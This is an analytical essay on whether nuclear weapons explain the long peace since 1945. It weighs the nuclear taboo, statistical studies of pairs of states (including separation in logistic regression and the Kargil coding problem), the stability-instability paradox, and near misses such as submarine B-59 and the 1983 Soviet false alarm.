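Tannenwald (1999) argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* that American leaders came to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable, not merely dangerous to use. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition of non-use". According to The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*, Paul thinks leaders hold back because the consequences would be horrendous and their country's reputation would suffer. Unlike leaders who obey a taboo, those who follow Paul's tradition weigh costs against benefits, so they might use nuclear weapons if the stakes were high enough.

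The clearest evidence of a taboo would be leaders refusing to use the bomb against an enemy that could not retaliate, even though it would have helped them win. Tannenwald's later book examines Japan in 1945, where the United States used the bomb, and Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, where it did not. America's enemies in the last three wars had no nuclear weapons at the time, so simple mutual deterrence cannot explain its restraint, although China and North Vietnam were allied with the nuclear-armed Soviet Union.

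The recorded reasons for not using nuclear weapons are mixed. In November 1950, President Truman told reporters that using the bomb in Korea was under active consideration. Pauly (2010) writes in *Containing the Atom* that this was untrue, but that the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead against it. This shows strong allied opposition only five years after Hiroshima, though Attlee also had to worry about a wider war that could reach Britain. The political scientist Stuart Kaufman quotes an American explanation from Tannenwald's research that nuclear use would have caused "domestic and international uproar" and harmed foreign policy everywhere. In 1991 there was also a military reason. Colin Powell, then the top American general, recalled in his memoirs that seriously damaging one Iraqi division spread across the desert would have taken a considerable number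 of small nuclear weapons.

A leader who fears an uproar is weighing consequences, which fits Paul's tradition of non-use better than it fits a taboo. But there would have been no uproar to fear unless many other people found nuclear use abhorrent, so a taboo among voters and allies can restrain a leader who does not share it.

Survey experiments suggest that American voters are a weak source of such restraint. In *Atomic Aversion*, which Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2013, respondents read about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria and chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on it. Among those told that the two strikes were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth preferred the nuclear one. Among those told that the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. In a 2017 study, Sagan and Valentino described a hypothetical war with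 Iran that the United States could end either by an invasion that would kill 20,000 Americans or by a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. A small majority preferred the nuclear strike.

But Kaufman cites a 2020 study in which most Americans accepted the taboo, and notes that many who reject it still favour restraint because American use might make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on this literature, objects that sorting motives into "rationalist" and "normative" hides the different ways states reach a decision. This seems right, since the same speaker often gives both kinds of reason. Answers about an imaginary scenario are a poor guide to what a president would do, but the experiments do make it hard to maintain that Americans in general find nuclear use unthinkable.

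A very strong taboo would also weaken the theory that the bomb kept the peace. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald calls nuclear use "practically unthinkable". If leaders could not bring themselves to use nuclear weapons, and their rivals knew it, threatening a nuclear response to a conventional invasion would not deter them. The taboo and nuclear deterrence can coexist only if leaders find nuclear use repugnant but their opponents are not sure that they would always refrain.

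### Great-power war

There is good evidence that attitudes to war changed. Mueller shows that before 1914 many writers praised war as necessary and progressive and despised peace as debasing and corrupt. After 1918 hardly anyone did. He suggests that the First World War had this effect because, unlike earlier disasters, it followed years of organised campaigning against war.

It is harder to show that these attitudes prevented wars. The clearest evidence would be a great power that expected to beat another with tolerable losses, had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation, and still refused to fight because it thought such wars were wrong. Since 1949, both sides have had nuclear weapons in every confrontation between Washington and Moscow, so any such case has to come from earlier. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia partly because their publics dreaded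 another war. This aversion restrained them, but Hitler did not share it, and war began a year later.

### Confounder or mediator

The bomb and the aversion to great-power war could be related in two ways. The bomb may have made people fear nuclear war, and that fear may have grown into a conviction that great powers must never fight, which then prevented wars. In that case, the norm is a mediator, a factor through which a cause produces its effect. Alternatively, the world wars and the peace movements may have produced the conviction, which would have prevented wars even without the bomb, and the bomb arrived at about the time the conviction took hold. The norm is then part of a rival explanation and can act as a confounder.

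Suppose that great powers with neither the bomb nor the norm would fight two wars per century, and that the bomb and the norm each halve the rate. With both, they would fight half a war per century. If the bomb created the norm, a world without the bomb would lack both and have two wars per century, so the bomb prevents one and a half. A study that held the norm constant, by comparing only periods in which it was equally strong, would measure the bomb's direct halving of the rate but omit its effect through the norm.

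If the norm arose independently, a world without the bomb would still have the norm and fight one war per century, so the bomb prevents only half a war per century. A study that ignores the norm would compare two wars per century before 1945 with half a war per century afterwards and credit the bomb with three times its real effect. The record of wars is the same whether the norm arose independently or because of the bomb, so researchers cannot determine which study to trust by counting wars.

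Strictly speaking, the confounder is the Second World War, because it led to the American bomb project and also discredited war. Holding the norm constant would then remove some of the credit wrongly given to the bomb. But it can also make the bomb look weaker than it is. If two countries are equally averse to war and only one has the bomb, the one without it must have got its aversion from something else, perhaps bitter experience, which may also restrain its leaders in other ways.

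Historical facts can help where statistics cannot. Two of the three norms existed before 1945, so the bomb did not create them. Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) traces the norm against conquest to President Woodrow Wilson and the successors who continued his opposition to territorial grabs. Goettlich finds a narrower restraint a century earlier. European empires conquered vast territories from other peoples, but between 1815 and 1914 they took no colonies from each other, and Britain and France avoided a war over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898. Most South American jurists of the time also denied that conquest gave any legal right.

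None of this shows that the older norms were strong enough to keep the peace, and the 1930s suggest they were not. The bomb may have strengthened them after 1945. If so, the aversion to war should have grown most in countries that expected to be nuclear targets, and politicians and campaigners of the late 1940s should have invoked Hiroshima more than the First World War. The aversion should also have weakened when people stopped worrying about nuclear war, as many did in the 1990s. It did not visibly do so, which slightly favours a norm independent of the bomb, though the arsenals remained and the great powers had few serious quarrels.

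The nuclear taboo is different because it could not exist without nuclear weapons, but fear of retaliation need not be its main source. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, Tannenwald credits antinuclear movements, states without the bomb and the United Nations, along with the eventual nuclear stalemate. The bomb therefore helped produce the taboo both by frightening governments and by provoking campaigns against nuclear weapons.

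### Ukraine since 2022

A norm that reliably prevented conquest would have prevented Russia's attempt to take over all of Ukraine. O'Mahoney's theory fits the invasion better, because it predicts that conquerors will disguise their conquests and that other states will reject the result. Russia called the war a "special military operation" and justified its annexations with referendums. In October 2022, 143 states voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn the annexations. Most of this required little sacrifice from the participants, as Fazal's argument implies. A peace settlement will be a harder test, and RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that international recognition of Russia's gains could tempt others to try the same. Goettlich thinks the prohibition is more likely to change in how states apply it than to disappear.

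Russia has made nuclear threats but has not carried any of them out. A taboo would explain this, but so would the reputational costs Paul describes, fear of NATO's response, or a belief that nuclear strikes would gain little on the battlefield. Deterrence may have protected Ukraine even though it has no nuclear weapons, because the United States had warned Russia of catastrophic consequences. This makes the war a weaker test of the taboo than it seems. If American intelligence was right that Putin seriously considered a nuclear strike in September 2022, he did not find it unthinkable. Only Russian records could show why Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

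Nuclear deterrence and an aversion to great-power war both predict that NATO and Russia would avoid fighting each other. In March 2022 President Biden said that a direct conflict between them would be World War III and had to be prevented, which is consistent with both Mueller's and Jervis's explanations. The military balance is more useful for distinguishing between them. In the Berlin crises the West expected to lose a conventional battle for the city, whereas in 2022 the Russian army struggled against Ukraine alone. NATO had much less reason to fear conventional defeat than it did in 1961, so nuclear fear is a more plausible explanation for its restraint. Nuclear fear is less necessary for explaining Russia's restraint, since a government that cannot defeat Ukraine has good reasons not to attack NATO's thirty members as well.

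When Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, annexed Kuwait in 1990, the United States led a coalition that drove it out, but no coalition has sent armies to drive Russia out of Ukraine. The comparison is imperfect, because Russia is also far stronger than Iraq was in other ways and can veto action by the UN Security Council. Still, it suggests that nuclear weapons can weaken the norm against conquest by protecting a conqueror from states that would otherwise enforce the norm, even while the weapons help keep peace between those states and the conqueror.

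## Statistical comparisons of nuclear and non-nuclear pairs of states

Iraq and Russia differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of nuclear weapons. Some political scientists have therefore compared thousands of pairs of states. They call a pair a dyad, and one pair in one year a dyad-year, so India and Pakistan in 1985 and in 1986 count as two dyad-years. For each dyad-year, a researcher records whether neither state, one or both had nuclear weapons, and whether a war or a lesser dispute took place. States do not get nuclear weapons at random, as patients in a drug trial get a treatment. The researcher therefore estimates whether pairs with nuclear weapons fight less often than pairs without them that are similar in other ways, such as distance, alliances and trade.

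Comparing pairs of states year by year provides many more observations than studying one long peace. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021) uses 566,221 dyad-years, each covering one pair of states in one year, from 1954 to 2010. But both states had nuclear weapons in only 1,115 of them, and very few dyad-years of any kind contain a war.

### A factor of 2.7 million

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war drop steeply when both states have nuclear weapons, and that war and lesser disputes both become more likely when only one state has them.

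In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) studied the same question with different methods. They point out that earlier work implied nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. In their own analysis, nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and did not differ significantly in minor disputes either. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more wars. Bell and Miller think this is because states take on wider interests once they have nuclear weapons, not because the weapons let them attack stronger neighbours safely.

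The figure of 2.7 million is absurd. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) gives the counts from Rauchhaus's data. Pairs in which at most one state had the bomb fought 62 wars in about 454,800 dyad-years, or one every 7,300 dyad-years. A rate 2.7 million times lower would mean that a pair of nuclear states fights about once in 20 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe. A few decades of data could not support such an estimate.

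It comes from the way logistic regression handles a category with no wars in it. Logistic regression is the usual tool for outcomes that either happen or don't. In its simplest form, it assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + βx

where p is the probability of war in a given dyad-year, and x is 1 if both states have nuclear weapons and 0 if not. The software looks for the values of α and β that make the actual record most probable. For the ordinary pairs this is easy, and α comes out at about −8.9. But Rauchhaus's data contain 805 dyad-years in which both states had the bomb, and no wars in any of them. The probability that fits those years best is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A β of −10 therefore fits better than −9, −15 fits better than −14, and there is no best value. The program stops when further improvement becomes too small to register, and prints whatever number it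 has reached. A factor of 2.7 million corresponds to a β of about −14.8, which says more about the software than about nuclear weapons.

Statisticians call this problem separation. It also makes the most common significance test, which divides the estimate by its standard error, unreliable. Rainey (2023), in *Hypothesis Tests under Separation*, illustrates this with an imaginary treatment that produces 500 successes in 500 cases, while 500 untreated cases all fail. If the treatment did nothing, the chance of this result would be about 2 in 10<sup>301</sup>. The usual test nevertheless gives a p-value of 0.998, as if there were no evidence of an effect. Rainey recommends comparing how well the model fits the data with and without an effect. On Rauchhaus's raw counts, that comparison gives a p-value of about 0.64, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

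Bell and Miller dealt with separation by using a penalised estimator, which keeps the estimate finite but can also reverse its direction. Beiser-McGrath shows that, in the simplest case, the most popular penalty amounts to adding half an observation to every category. The extra half a war barely changes the rate for other pairs, which fought 62 wars. Nuclear pairs fought none, so it gives them a rate of one war per 1,612 dyad-years, about four and a half times the rate for other pairs. (Beiser-McGrath rounds the rates first and gets six.) The correction would thus suggest that nuclear weapons cause war, even though no two nuclear states in the data fought one. Other penalties avoid this reversal, but with no wars between nuclear states, the size of the estimate depends heavily on which penalty the researcher picks.

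### How many wars to expect

The underlying difficulty is easier to see without a regression. Suppose that non-nuclear pairs fight 100 wars in 500,000 dyad-years, or one every 5,000, and that the record also contains 2,000 nuclear dyad-years. If nuclear weapons had no effect, we would expect 2,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.4 wars between nuclear pairs, and the probability of seeing none would be e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 67 per cent.

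If nuclear weapons had no effect, the expected number of wars within nuclear pairs in Rauchhaus's data would be only 0.11, and the chance of seeing none would be about 90 per cent. The likelihood ratio favouring the hypothesis that nuclear weapons abolish war over the hypothesis that they do nothing is therefore about 1.1. Counting the years since 1945 at the lowest earlier rate of great-power war gave a ratio of 5. Rauchhaus's data provide weaker evidence, despite containing hundreds of thousands of observations, because nearly all of them concern pairs of states that were never likely to fight.

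Waiting for more data doesn't help much, because a record with no wars would pass the 5 per cent threshold only if the expected number of wars were about three. At the invented rate, that takes 15,000 nuclear dyad-years. Today's nine nuclear states form thirty-six pairs, so they would need more than four centuries to accumulate that many.

### The Kargil war

Because so few wars are expected, a single case can reverse the result. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought for about two months to remove them.

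Whether the 1999 Kargil conflict counts as a war depends on which estimate of deaths is used. Bailo and Goldsmith cite an estimate of more than 1,000, which meets the standard threshold. Steve Miller's *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* introduces a newer dataset in which the fighting may have killed as few as 352. Miller explains that the older dispute data treat Kargil as the end of a confrontation that began in 1993, and that the total reaches around 1,000 only by adding up many small engagements over a long period. The older data also list Kargil as a war for Pakistan but not for India, which is hard to make sense of.

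Rauchhaus's data show no wars between nuclear states, so they evidently leave out the Kargil War. Including it would give one war in 805 dyad-years, about nine times the rate for other pairs. The apparent effect of nuclear weapons, from preventing war entirely to making it much more likely, therefore depends on how one conflict is coded. Neither result is strong evidence of an effect, because if nuclear weapons made no difference, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance of at least one war in that many dyad-years.

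Kargil's classification also depends on how researchers date the war and Pakistan's nuclear status. A researcher who assigns each war to the year in which the confrontation started has to put Kargil in 1993. Bailo and Goldsmith treat Pakistan as a nuclear state from 1990, which makes Kargil a war between two nuclear powers. A researcher who dates Pakistan's nuclear status from its 1998 tests would have to count Kargil as a war that began before Pakistan had the bomb.

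### Which pairs belong in the comparison

Bailo and Goldsmith object to including every pair of states in the world. In a pooled analysis, Botswana and Costa Rica count for as much as India and Pakistan, although there is no basis for judging what Botswana and Costa Rica would want from each other if both had nuclear weapons. Including such pairs overstates how peaceful states with something to fight about would have been without nuclear weapons.

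The nuclear pairs are a mixed group too. Bailo and Goldsmith score each pair's conflict from 0 to 6, according to how much force the two states used against each other and how many people died. The average is 0.01 for pairs without nuclear weapons, 0.04 where one state has them and 0.25 where both do. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict at all, among them Britain and France. The five most hostile pairs, led by India and Pakistan, account for more than four fifths of the nuclear total, so it would be naive to conclude from the averages alone that nuclear weapons are very dangerous.

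Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed Bell and Miller's data with this problem in mind. He argues that their results depend on including all pairs of states and on assuming that pairs with the same recorded characteristics are equally prone to fight. When he accounted for differences between pairs in other ways, the evidence that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive became less robust, but the finding that other states are less likely to target a nuclear-armed state in a military dispute held up well.

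Beardsley and Asal (2009) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study, *Nuclear weapons as shields*. They examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that the opponents of nuclear states hold back from violence during crises, but that nuclear weapons have little effect on how often crises occur.

This finding is probably the best statistical evidence that nuclear deterrence works, but it does little to explain the long peace. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, dyad-years with one nuclear state outnumber those with two by about forty-six to one, so a finding about who attacks nuclear states mostly concerns opponents without nuclear weapons. It also concerns disputes, which are far more common than wars and often involve no more than a threat. A great power that hesitates to send ships towards a nuclear rival may well hesitate even more to start a war, but that is an inference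 from the finding.

### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear states that avoid fighting each other directly may continue their rivalry indirectly. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies disagree because they left out indirect conflict. They add a measure of it and find that pairs in which both states have nuclear weapons are significantly more likely to engage in it. *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative discussion based on their article, gives proxy war, help for other countries' armed forces, covert action and cyber operations as examples. The Soviet Union armed North Vietnam against the United States, and the United States later armed the Afghan resistance against the Soviet Union, but a dataset of direct clashes between the superpowers would miss most of this involvement.

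Atwell and Logan's result fits the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in the 1960s. When both rivals have a second-strike capability, a threat to answer a border raid with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, so a state that wants to change the status quo can risk a raid or pay someone else to carry one out.

Bailo and Goldsmith note that Jervis rejected the last step, because a state that starts a small fight can't be sure it will stay small. The paradox is therefore hard to reconcile with Schelling's account of deterrence. If leaders are confident that they can keep a fight limited, the paradox should be strong, but the bomb should do little to prevent limited conventional wars. If they are not confident, the bomb should discourage small fights as well as large ones.

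The game theorist Robert Powell built a model in which both can be partly true. A challenger decides how much force to use. Using more force makes the challenger more likely to win if the fighting stays conventional, but also makes nuclear war more likely. A stronger state may therefore leave much of its army unused, which gives an opening to a weaker state that cares more about the issue. Powell has Kashmir in mind, where India has the larger army and Pakistan is usually thought to care more.

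Pakistan acted boldly at Kargil and India showed restraint, but it is disputed whether nuclear weapons were the reason. India's cabinet forbade its forces to cross the dividing line, though they had crossed into Pakistani territory in the wars of 1965 and 1971, according to *Conditional restraint* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. V. P. Malik, who commanded the Indian army, said that political leaders wanted international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly doubts that foreign opinion could have held back a government facing an angry public and an election, and infers that Pakistan's bomb did. *Conditional restraint* denies that Kargil is a case of nuclear deterrence, and *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, in War on the Rocks, disputes that the bomb explains Pakistan's boldness. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the matter, and they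 seem to be right.

Researchers have used a statistical method called synthetic control to estimate how much conflict a pair of states would have had if they had not both acquired nuclear weapons. The method takes other pairs that had a similar history of conflict in the years before the original two states both had the bomb, and weights them so that their combined record matches the original pair's as closely as possible over those years. The combined record in later years is the estimate. Only three rivalries had enough data for this method.

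| Pair | Both nuclear from | Largest parts of the mixture | Conflict afterwards, compared with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel (57%), Greece–Turkey (32%) | Much higher |
| China and India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica (53%), Greece–Turkey (35%) | About the same, near zero |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia (35%), Greece–Turkey (29%) | Lower, but with only four years of data |

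The paradox therefore fits one case in three. Powell's version does slightly better, because neither China nor India cared enough about their border in those years for his model to predict more fighting. But it fails for North Korea, which is much weaker than the United States and has far more at stake.

Even the result for India and Pakistan is open to doubt. More than half of the mixture consists of Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty in 1979, so the estimate of how a non-nuclear India and Pakistan would have behaved in the 1990s depends heavily on two countries that had already settled their quarrel, which India and Pakistan had not. Bailo and Goldsmith also date the start of the insurgency in Kashmir to 1987, before Pakistan had the bomb by their reckoning, and the insurgency could have raised tensions by itself. In addition, the scale treats every conflict with at least 1,000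 deaths alike, and the study averages scores over five years, so the years around Kargil score higher than the years around the wars of 1965 and 1971, which killed more people. Someone who cares about large wars could conclude from the same history that India and Pakistan became less dangerous to each other after 1990.

Bailo and Goldsmith's method cannot assess the US-Soviet rivalry, the one that matters most for the long peace, because their data begin in 1954 and the Soviet Union had the bomb by 1949. Simpler graphs of conflict between the superpowers show a rise after 1945 but no clear further increase once both had nuclear weapons. Conflict between China and the Soviet Union increased after China's first nuclear test in 1964, then died down within about two decades.

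Atwell and Logan's finding can support either side of the nuclear debate. If proxy wars replaced direct wars that would otherwise have happened, they are a sign that the bomb prevented those wars, but if they were added to a peace that would have held anyway, the bomb made the world more violent. Nuclear weapons may also not have caused many of the proxy wars, because nuclear states tend to be powerful, with interests far from home and weapons to give away. The superpowers would probably have backed opposite sides in many places even without the bomb. The finding does undermine the assumption that two states at peace are not in conflict. Most of the people who die in a proxy war belong to neither nuclear state, and a count of great-power wars leaves them out.

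### States that want the bomb

Governments don't acquire nuclear weapons at random. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, two years before China's first test, and Pakistan had lost its eastern half in a war with India in 1971. *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and finds that countries receiving such help are more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially when they face security threats. Beardsley and Asal find that states with weapons programmes are more prone to crises. Some of those crises may be about the programme, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but part of the danger surely existed before the programme began.

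This kind of selection can hide a pacifying effect. If nuclear pairs would have fought more than other pairs without the bomb, but fought equally often with it, then the bomb reduced fighting between them. The invented example had 2,000 nuclear dyad-years without a war, and the table shows how much the conclusion depends on how warlike those pairs would have been without nuclear weapons.

| Risk of war without the bomb, compared with ordinary pairs | Expected wars | Chance of none if the bomb does nothing | Likelihood ratio for abolition |
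|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.4 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 5 times | 2 | 14% | 7.4 |
| 10 times | 4 | 1.8% | 55 |
| 20 times | 8 | 0.03% | about 3,000 |

A record without wars is strong evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war if nuclear pairs would otherwise have been ten times as likely to fight as ordinary pairs, but not if they were like Britain and France, which were unlikely to fight anyway. If Kargil counts as a war, nuclear weapons do not abolish war. With that one war in the record, the evidence that they reduce the risk is also weaker, because even at ten times the ordinary risk there would be about a 9 per cent chance of one war or none if nuclear weapons had no effect.

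The regressions adjust for past conflict, distance, power and other measured factors, but they can't adjust for what nobody has measured. Comparing a pair of states with its own past removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as an old religious quarrel, but not the effect of things that change. For example, a government may build the bomb because it expects danger, and the fighting that follows will then look as if the bomb caused it.

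### Allies under the umbrella

Comparisons between pairs also assume that one pair's nuclear weapons do not affect other pairs. This was plainly untrue during the Cold War. West Germany and Czechoslovakia count as a non-nuclear pair because neither had nuclear weapons of its own, yet an attack by either on the other could have brought in both superpowers. If they stayed at peace for that reason, nuclear weapons prevented a war between states counted as unaffected by them, which is known as a spillover effect.

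Suppose that, without the bomb, every pair in the invented example would have fought twice as often, with 200 wars among the ordinary pairs instead of 100. Suppose also that the bomb halves the risk of war for nuclear pairs through deterrence, and for all other pairs through alliances and superpower pressure. Both groups then still fight one war every 5,000 dyad-years. Even with unlimited data, a comparison would find no difference between them, and the researcher would report that nuclear weapons have no effect, although they had prevented a hundred wars. A null result like Bell and Miller's therefore doesn't refute the nuclear peace, even apart from the small number of wars it is based on.

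An effect that large is implausible for the whole world, since no nuclear umbrella covered most of these pairs, but it is more plausible for Europe. It is also unclear how well such protection works. Suh's *Nuclear balance and extended deterrence* notes that researchers have paid little attention to testing the popular idea that nuclear superiority makes a promise to defend allies more credible.

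Spillovers can also make nuclear weapons seem to prevent more war than they do. If nuclear rivals arm opposite sides in conflicts elsewhere, some of the resulting wars will be between states without nuclear weapons. Those wars raise the rate of war in the comparison group, which makes the nuclear pairs look more peaceful. Only a count of wars across the whole international system would include both kinds of spillover, but there is only one such system to observe, and it has had very few great-power wars.

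## Near misses, luck and the bias of having survived

Great-power wars are too rare for researchers to learn much from them, but near misses are more common. These are accidents, false alarms or crises that could have led to nuclear use but did not. If several came close to disaster, luck may explain much of the 81 years without nuclear use since 1945, and nobody can count on another 81. The same incidents are reassuring if safeguards stopped each one by a wide margin.

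### What luck means

In an interview with CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist who studies nuclear luck, uses "luck" for cases in which control over the weapons and the crisis doesn't explain why no unwanted explosion occurred. A good outcome is lucky in this sense if it depended on something outside the control of the people managing the danger. This is more exact than what people usually mean when they say the world was lucky in 1962, which is that disaster was likely and didn't happen.

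We cannot infer from luck in this sense how likely a disaster was. Someone who crosses a quiet country road blindfolded is lucky to reach the other side, since nothing they did kept the cars away, but the chance of an accident may be only one in 500. So even if a historian shows that a crisis ended safely by luck, it may not have come close to disaster.

The concept of luck is still useful because it reminds us that the absence of nuclear war doesn't prove that nuclear weapons were under control. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence about control is dangerous, and finds it especially strong in France. He also disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. Lewis and Pelopidas (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, note that many people, especially in nuclear states,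 see the decades since 1945 as an era of successful non-use.

### Sagan and Waltz on accidents

Waltz based his confidence on how leaders behave. According to Francis Gavin's summary for the Cato Institute, Waltz and Jervis expected states to back off far short of nuclear war. On this view, the record since 1945 is what we would expect if fear made governments careful.

Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* examines the organisations that handle nuclear weapons. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose many parts affect each other in unplanned ways and leave little time to step in. Extra safeguards don't always help, because each new device can fail in new ways and people relax when they think another device will catch their mistakes. People also hide errors that could hurt their careers, which keeps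 the organisation from learning.

Gavin finds in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* that nuclear weapons had contradictory effects. He thinks fear of thermonuclear war no doubt made Soviet and American leaders hesitate, but also that nobody can read the history of mistakes and accidents without some terror. The two views are partly compatible, since a president can be very cautious while a radar operator or a submarine captain makes a terrible mistake.

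Neither theory predicts an accidental nuclear war in any particular decade, so the absence of one doesn't help much in choosing between them. The details of incidents are more useful. If Sagan is right, they should show barriers failing together and organisations covering up the failures afterwards, whereas if Waltz is right, they should show problems being stopped early, with several barriers still intact.

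### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were hunting the Soviet diesel submarine B-59. The Americans did not know that it carried one nuclear torpedo, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to signal that it should surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reproduces cables and ships' logs that document the pursuit. Historians rely mainly on the memories of Soviet sailors for what happened on board, and these became public more than thirty years later.

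The best-known account is the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. Orlov led the submarine's radio-intercept team. The temperature in the compartments had reached 45 to 50 degrees and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow. After about four hours of explosions, Savitsky lost his temper, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that the war might already have started. He then consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface.

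Orlov mentions no vote, though many retellings include one. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a specialist blog, describes three officers holding "the most important vote in the history of the Nuclear Age". National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives the usual version, in which one officer backed Savitsky but Arkhipov refused, and adds that the details are controversial.

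Other accounts put the worst moment after B-59 had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) reports a 2012 account by Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. Ketov said that an American aircraft flew low over B-59, and Savitsky, thinking he was under attack, called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. Peace News, drawing on a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, gives a slightly different sequence, based on the memories of two crew members. In their version, Savitsky got below and gave the order, and the signals officer got stuck behind him, which left Arkhipov above to read an American apology flashed by searchlight.

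Arkhipov told the story in public only once, in 1997, in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He said that the aircraft's searchlights had blinded the captain, Savitsky, and left him physically unable to give orders, and that by the time Savitsky could see again, the plane was clearly firing past the submarine. Arkhipov mentioned an emergency dive only as something that could have happened, and left out his own part. He was also angry with the newspaper that had broken the story, so his silence about a nuclear order is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

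The pursuit and the torpedo are well established. An order to prepare the torpedo is probable, since several people recalled one. But none of these four men witnessed the exchange on the tower, and in 2002 the brigade's other commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order. The formal vote has the least support. The report that the commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention the incident. If the incident happened, they concealed it from their superiors, as Sagan's theory would predict.

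How close B-59 came to firing depends on which barriers remained. According to Peace News, Savitsky needed the consent of two other officers. On another of the submarines, B-130, the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo told the captain he could not arm it without permission from headquarters. If that rule also applied on B-59 and the officer there would have obeyed it, Savitsky, though furious, was still some way from causing a nuclear explosion. If he needed only the consent of two exhausted officers in the same hot compartment, he was much closer. The Russian files on the submarine deployment, which remain closed, might show what the rules were and whether a lock or only an order enforced them.

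Orlov thought an accident was a bigger danger than an unauthorised launch. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concludes that unreliable communications and malfunctioning equipment might have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

By Pelopidas's definition, this was luck for Kennedy and Khrushchev, who were managing the crisis but had no control over the conversation on B-59. It was partly luck for the Soviet navy too. A senior officer who calms a captain is a reasonable safeguard, but Arkhipov could be on only one of the four submarines, and it was an accident that a man got stuck in a stairway.

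The incident also provides little evidence that deterrence worked. Schelling argued that a risk leaders know about may make them careful, but US leaders did not know about this one.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. The alarm came when relations with Washington were very poor, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner.

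Petrov could not launch anything, although popular versions of the story put his finger on the button. His job was to judge the warning and report it, and the political leadership would decide whether to retaliate. He later gave sensible reasons for judging the warning false: a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, the system was new and he didn't trust it, and ground radars had detected nothing. Most of this account comes from interviews he gave years later.

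The case for the safeguards is stronger here than on B-59. The Soviet Union had two independent means of detection, and a trained officer compared them and correctly concluded that the alarm was false. If he had passed it on as genuine, the radars would still have shown no missiles a few minutes later. But Petrov also said that his colleagues were professional soldiers, who might have followed the instructions and reported an attack. If so, the outcome depended partly on luck in who was on duty.

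To judge how close the false alarm came to causing a war, we would need to know how Soviet commanders treated alarms that officers reported as real. Petrov may have prevented a war if the leadership was prepared to launch on a satellite warning alone, but if commanders always waited for radar confirmation, he spared them only about fifteen minutes of alarm. The case also illustrates Sagan's argument about safeguards, because satellites that the Soviet Union built to get earlier warning of an attack produced a false alarm.

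In *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos counts the false alarm and Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held in November 1983, as cases of nuclear luck, and argues that such experiences shaped how both governments made decisions. If leaders learn from near misses, the risk may have fallen over time, although they can't learn from those they never hear about.

### What survival is worth

If the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, the probability of 81 years without one is 0.92 (0.999<sup>81</sup>) at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent and 0.44 (0.99<sup>81</sup>) at 1 per cent. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower risk is only about 2, so someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should now be 68 per cent confident in the lower one.

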